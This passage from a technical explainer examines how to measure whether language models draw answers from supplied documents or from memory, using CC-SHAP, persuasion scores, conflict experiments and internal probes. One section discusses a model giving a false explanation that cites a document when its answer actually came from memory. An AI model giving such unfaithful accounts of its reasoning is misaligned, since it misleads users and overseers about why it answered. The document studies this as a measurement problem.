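The lower score is reasonable if the model's explanation is that "Berlin" came from the document. But the explanation might instead be that the model had already learned the answer and that the document confirms it. This could be accurate and still get a low score, because the model has to use the document to write the part about confirmation. If the model also generated the explanation from memory, both profiles would consist mainly of the question, and CC-SHAP would be high whatever the document contained.

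Comparing only the context scores, without the question, avoids this, but the rescaling then magnifies small errors. Suppose the explanation and the answer both depend only on the first of five sentences. Sampling error or damage to the text gives each of the other four sentences a score of 0.01 or −0.01.

| | Sentence 1 | Each of the other four | Cosine similarity with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
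| Fact is new: Shapley values | 0.80 | ±0.01 | |
| Fact is new: contribution ratios | 0.95 | ±0.01 | 1.00 |
| Model knows the fact: Shapley values | 0.02 | ±0.01 | |
| Model knows the fact: contribution ratios | 0.33 | ±0.17 | 0.71 |

The errors are the same size in both cases, but they make up two thirds of the profile when the model knows the fact. If the errors were spread over 100 tokens instead of four sentences, the similarity would be only 0.20. The problem can also affect just part of an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank give every output token equal weight, so the mostly random ratios for a word the model already knew would count as much as the meaningful ones for a word it took from the document.

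The similarity would stay high if the errors shrank along with the effect of the context. Sampling errors probably do shrink to some extent, because when the context barely matters, its words can't add much in any order, as long as the question stays in the prompt. But masking words can still disturb the model when it knows the answer. If this affects the answer and the explanation alike, it raises the similarity, as in the earlier example of damaged text.

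If the context's total effect on either the answer or the explanation is no larger than the change from deleting a few irrelevant sentences, attribution profiles over the context alone are too unreliable to compare.

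## What do the scores show when the context contradicts what the model knows?

In a knowledge conflict, the context and the model's weights support different answers. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and supplies a travel brochure that wrongly gives it as Sydney. The model still answers "Canberra", but with less confidence than before. The probabilities are invented:

| Answer scored | Without the brochure | With the brochure | Change in probability | Change in log-probability (natural log) |
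|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (from memory) | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Sydney (from the brochure) | 0.02 | 0.35 | +0.33 | +2.86 |

Attribution methods usually score the answer the model gave. Here, that gives a total context effect of −0.30 and a negative score for the sentence about Sydney. A tool that lists only the highest-scoring sentences would leave that one out, so a reader might think the brochure had made no difference. Scoring "Sydney" instead shows that the brochure made the wrong answer 17.5 times as likely. If the software sampled its answers, about 35 of every hundred people who asked the question would get "Sydney".

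The simplest version of the score from *How Persuasive is Your Context?* is the change in the probability of a chosen target answer, which would be +0.33 for "Sydney". The paper tested the score on 500 questions about official languages, each with a context that named a wrong language. Some contexts had high scores even though the model's most likely answer still didn't match them, so checking only that answer would have missed their effect.

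### Putting both effects in one number

A contrastive value function compares two answers directly. If $X$ is the remembered answer and $Y$ the answer in the document, its value for a set $S$ of sources is

$$v(S) = \log p(Y \mid S, Q) - \log p(X \mid S, Q)$$

In the example, the contrast rises from −3.81 without the brochure to −0.54 with it. The rise of 3.27 is the 2.86 that "Sydney" gained in log-probability plus the 0.41 that "Canberra" lost. The odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra" went from 1:45 to 7:12, a 26-fold increase. A positive change favours the document's answer, whichever answer the model gave. By the additivity axiom, a source's Shapley value for the contrast is its value for $\log p(Y)$ minus its value for $\log p(X)$.

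The contrast leaves out every other answer. If the brochure made "Melbourne" almost certain and reduced the probabilities of the other two cities by the same factor, the contrast wouldn't change. It can also be large when the model's behaviour hardly changes. If "Sydney" rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 while "Canberra" stayed at 0.90, the contrast would rise by 4.6, more than in the original example. So it is best to report the four probabilities as well.

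### Shares and explanations in a conflict

The context's share of all contributions hides the direction of the effect because it uses absolute values. The table compares the brochure with a document that raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.90. It counts the question and the document as one player each and assumes that "Canberra" has a probability of zero without the question.

| Document | Question's Shapley value | Document's Shapley value | Document's share |
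|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts "Canberra" (0.90 to 0.60) | 0.75 | −0.15 | 17% |
| Supports "Canberra" (0.60 to 0.90) | 0.75 | +0.15 | 17% |

CC-SHAP keeps the signs, so the answer's profile in the first case is 0.83 for the question and −0.17 for the brochure. The model might explain its answer by citing the brochure, although the answer came from memory. If 30% of the explanation's profile comes from the question and 70% from the brochure, CC-SHAP is only 0.21, which is rightly low because the explanation is false.

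But an honest explanation could get the same score, because the model has to take "Sydney" from the brochure to write that the brochure wrongly gives Sydney.

| Explanation of "Canberra" | Question | Brochure | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brochure gives Canberra as the capital (false) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| The brochure gives Sydney, but it is wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Australia built Canberra to be its capital | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

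The explanation that never mentions the conflict gets by far the highest score. Comparing only the brochure's contributions wouldn't help, because they are negative for the answer and positive for both of the first two explanations. If the brochure were a single source, CC-SHAP would be −1 for both explanations. A negative contribution to the answer is still a useful warning that the model answered against the document, but someone has to read the explanation to see whether it mentions this.

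### Persuasion and susceptibility

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) proposed two measures of how easily a context changes a model's answers. One is the persuasion score $\psi(c, q)$ of a context $c$ for a question $q$, which is the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the context.

The brochure's score is 0.73 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), counting all cities other than Canberra and Sydney as one answer. A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts, $\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$. It describes how firmly the model holds its answer about a particular person, place or thing, rather than how persuasive any one context is.

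Du and colleagues compare the model's answers in a given context with its average answers over all the contexts, not with its answers to the question alone. Susceptibility therefore equals the mutual information between context and answer, but it also depends on which contexts the experimenter chose. If every context named Sydney and had the same effect, susceptibility would be zero however much the model's answer had changed, because no context would differ from the average.

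The tests covered six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 122 kinds of question. Half of the people, places and things in the questions were real and half were invented. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than those that didn't, for at least 95% of the open questions and 83% of the yes-or-no questions. Adding a word like "definitely" made contexts more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions.

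With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and the answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

A high persuasion score doesn't mean that the model accepted the context's claim. Du and colleagues compared contexts that got the model to give their answer with contexts that left its original answer in place. The first group scored significantly higher for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. They also approximated the whole answer by its first token, so the score can't distinguish between answers that start with the same token. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*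 (2026) describes a later variant, the coherent persuasion score, intended to measure changes in the answer's meaning.

### How often do models follow the context?

The Pythia models are old and were not trained to follow instructions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five much newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The context was a single sentence that confidently gave a different answer. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

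| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model has already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 41% |

For the middle column, Jeripity Venkata put the model's own answer into the conversation, then wrote that a new source disagreed and asked again. This had the largest effect on questions about well-known subjects. In the top third of questions by their subjects' Wikipedia page views, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contradicting sentence 98.7% of the time when it came before the question and 71.7% when it came after the model's answer.

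The last column covers 100 of the questions. Jeripity Venkata's summary gives a range of 6% to 71% for this condition, apparently because it leaves out responses that contained neither answer. About half of Gemini's responses contained neither, so the percentages above use all 100 questions. When told to use only the document, every model almost always did.

These rates overstate how readily context overrides the models' knowledge, because without any context the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. The sentence they were given therefore often contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. The study is also a single-author preprint, and it used a lone sentence as context, which is a simpler test than a real document.

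*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used longer passages and kept only questions that the model answered consistently under several wordings. One question was about what made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. If a model attributed them to a boulder, a passage that attributed them to Mars's gravity would be a plausible contradiction, while one about a dance party would be implausible. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and choose from four answers. Its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

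That is much worse than GPT-5.5's result in the table, where the same kind of instruction nearly always worked. The model version and the evidence may both be part of the reason. Sun and colleagues took their questions from datasets in which real sources support different answers, and Jeripity Venkata's instruction warned that the document might contain errors. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, didn't always work in Sun and colleagues' tests either. GPT-5.2's accuracy under that instruction was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model than when it agreed with the model.

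Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradicting passage could make models rely on it at least as much as adding a written justification did. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared 27 models and found that most relied more on claims in documents than on claims by the user.

The total context effect is therefore hard to interpret without the full prompt. If the document's answer is scored, the same sentence could have an effect near 1 under one instruction and near 0 under another. The score depends on the question and the instructions as well as the sentence, so it isn't a fixed measure of how persuasive the sentence is.

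### How training changes the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of 50,000 invented people, varying three properties of the text to find out where these preferences come from.

When each person's details appeared only once per document, the models learned to recall facts but not to use the context. When the details appeared twice, in different words, the models learned both skills, but they always followed the context when it contradicted a fact, even one they had learned well. Kim and colleagues then changed 1% of the details in the first of the two mentions, so that the context was occasionally wrong. As training went on, the models came to prefer memory, but they also lost much of their ability to use the context, and could find the right detail about an unfamiliar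 person only 31.5% of the time.

Making some people appear much more often than others in the training text raised this figure to 84.0%. The models then relied on memory for people who appeared often and on the context for those who appeared rarely. Kim and colleagues suggest that rare facts maintain the models' ability to use context, because the models can't predict them from memory alone.

Training after this first stage can reverse the preference. These are the results for two larger models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions:

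| Model | Followed the context, before | Followed the context, after | Kept the remembered answer, before | Kept the remembered answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 5% | 78% | 87% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | 39% | 72% | 55% | 21% |

This may help explain why the newer models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed the context so often. The experiments with invented people are good evidence about cause and effect in small models, because Kim and colleagues changed one property at a time. The evidence is weaker for real models. Like the small models, Pythia moved from relying on context towards relying on memory during its original training, but nobody varied its training data to find out why.

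### Detecting the source inside the model

In a conflict, the answer itself usually reveals its source, because "Sydney" points to the brochure and "Canberra" to memory. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used such cases to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer's source from the model's internal values. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this confuses where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction. They trained their own probe on examples without conflicts.

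To get labels, they took passages from Wikipedia and used three prompts to check whether a model could name a person, place or thing in the passage without seeing it. If the model could, they removed every mention of the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the context. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

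The main version of the probe combines the model's hidden states $h_\ell$ from all layers and turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory:

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Bigr)$$

Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which sum to 1, along with $w$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes, so a perfect probe gets 1. On new examples, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92 using the first token of the answer, and a slightly more complex probe reached 0.96 using the last token of the name. A classifier given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to predict some of the labels but not most of them.

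Accuracy was also high on two other sets of questions (0.92 to nearly 1), but every question in one set came with a passage and none in the other did, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether there was a passage. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting whether there was a passage.

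The probe did worse on two harder tests. On prompts that contradicted the model's knowledge, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, which was better than the earlier probe's 0.64 to 0.76 but far below its own result on ordinary examples. When the answer appeared as a decoy in an unrelated paragraph, it scored 0.724, so it probably relies partly on whether the answer is somewhere in the prompt.

### Does a probe avoid the limits of ablation?

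A probe leaves the prompt intact, so damaged text can't distort its result. It needs only one run of the model, and it doesn't split the credit for a repeated fact among the copies. It can also attribute an answer to memory or to the context when the model already knows what the context contains. On questions that the model could answer from either source, Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context.

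This doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-zero scores that ablation gives in such cases, because ablation measures how much removing the document changes the answer, while a probe is supposed to detect which source the model used. For example, a person who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might still read the answer off a sheet of paper, even though they would give the same answer without it.

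Nobody knows the right answer for the cases behind the 87.1%. In the training examples, the name was in the passage whenever the label was "context" and missing whenever the label was "memory". A probe that had learned only to detect the name in the prompt would also choose "context" when the model knows the name and the passage contains it. Brink and colleagues point out that the result shows the probe isn't simply detecting whether the model knows the fact, but the result doesn't show that the model read the answer from the passage.

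One could replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" in the document and see whether the model's answer changes too. But the document would then contradict what the model knows, and the model may treat it differently from a document that agrees. A probe is hardly needed when the two conflict, because that is when the true source of the answer is easiest to establish. It would be most useful when they agree, but its results are then hardest to check.

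Brink and colleagues also found that answers were more often wrong when the probe indicated a different source from the one the question required. The error rate was up to about 70% higher when the question required the model's memory but the probe indicated an irrelevant passage, and about 30% higher when the question required the passage but the probe indicated memory. These are relative increases, so a 70% rise would take an error rate from 20% to 34%.

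These results are also correlations, and harder questions could both confuse the probe and cause more errors. If the model had taken its answer from an irrelevant passage, the answer should nearly always have been wrong. A 70% increase could bring the error rate close to 100% only if the rate among the other answers was already near 60%. If that rate was much lower, many of the supposed mismatches were probably mistakes by the probe.

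A probe also provides less detail than ablation. It doesn't identify the sentence that mattered, and its output doesn't measure how much each source contributed. A value of 0.6 means the probe scores "memory" slightly higher than "context", not that 60% of the answer came from memory. In the Australian example, a correct output of "memory" wouldn't show that the brochure had lowered the probability of "Canberra" by 0.30. Each model needs its own probe and access to its hidden states, and Brink and colleagues acknowledge that theirs performs poorly on answers without a clear name.

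A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier studies, which changed a model's internal values to make it follow either the context or its memory. Their success shows that those values can control the choice, but not that the unmodified model makes the choice that way. To investigate, the paper swaps internal values between prompts that attribute the contradicting claim to a more or a less authoritative source. A similar experiment could test Brink and colleagues' probe. If changing the values the probe relies on also changed whether the model followed the context or its memory, that would be better evidence that the probe detects the source of the answer and not just a sign of it.
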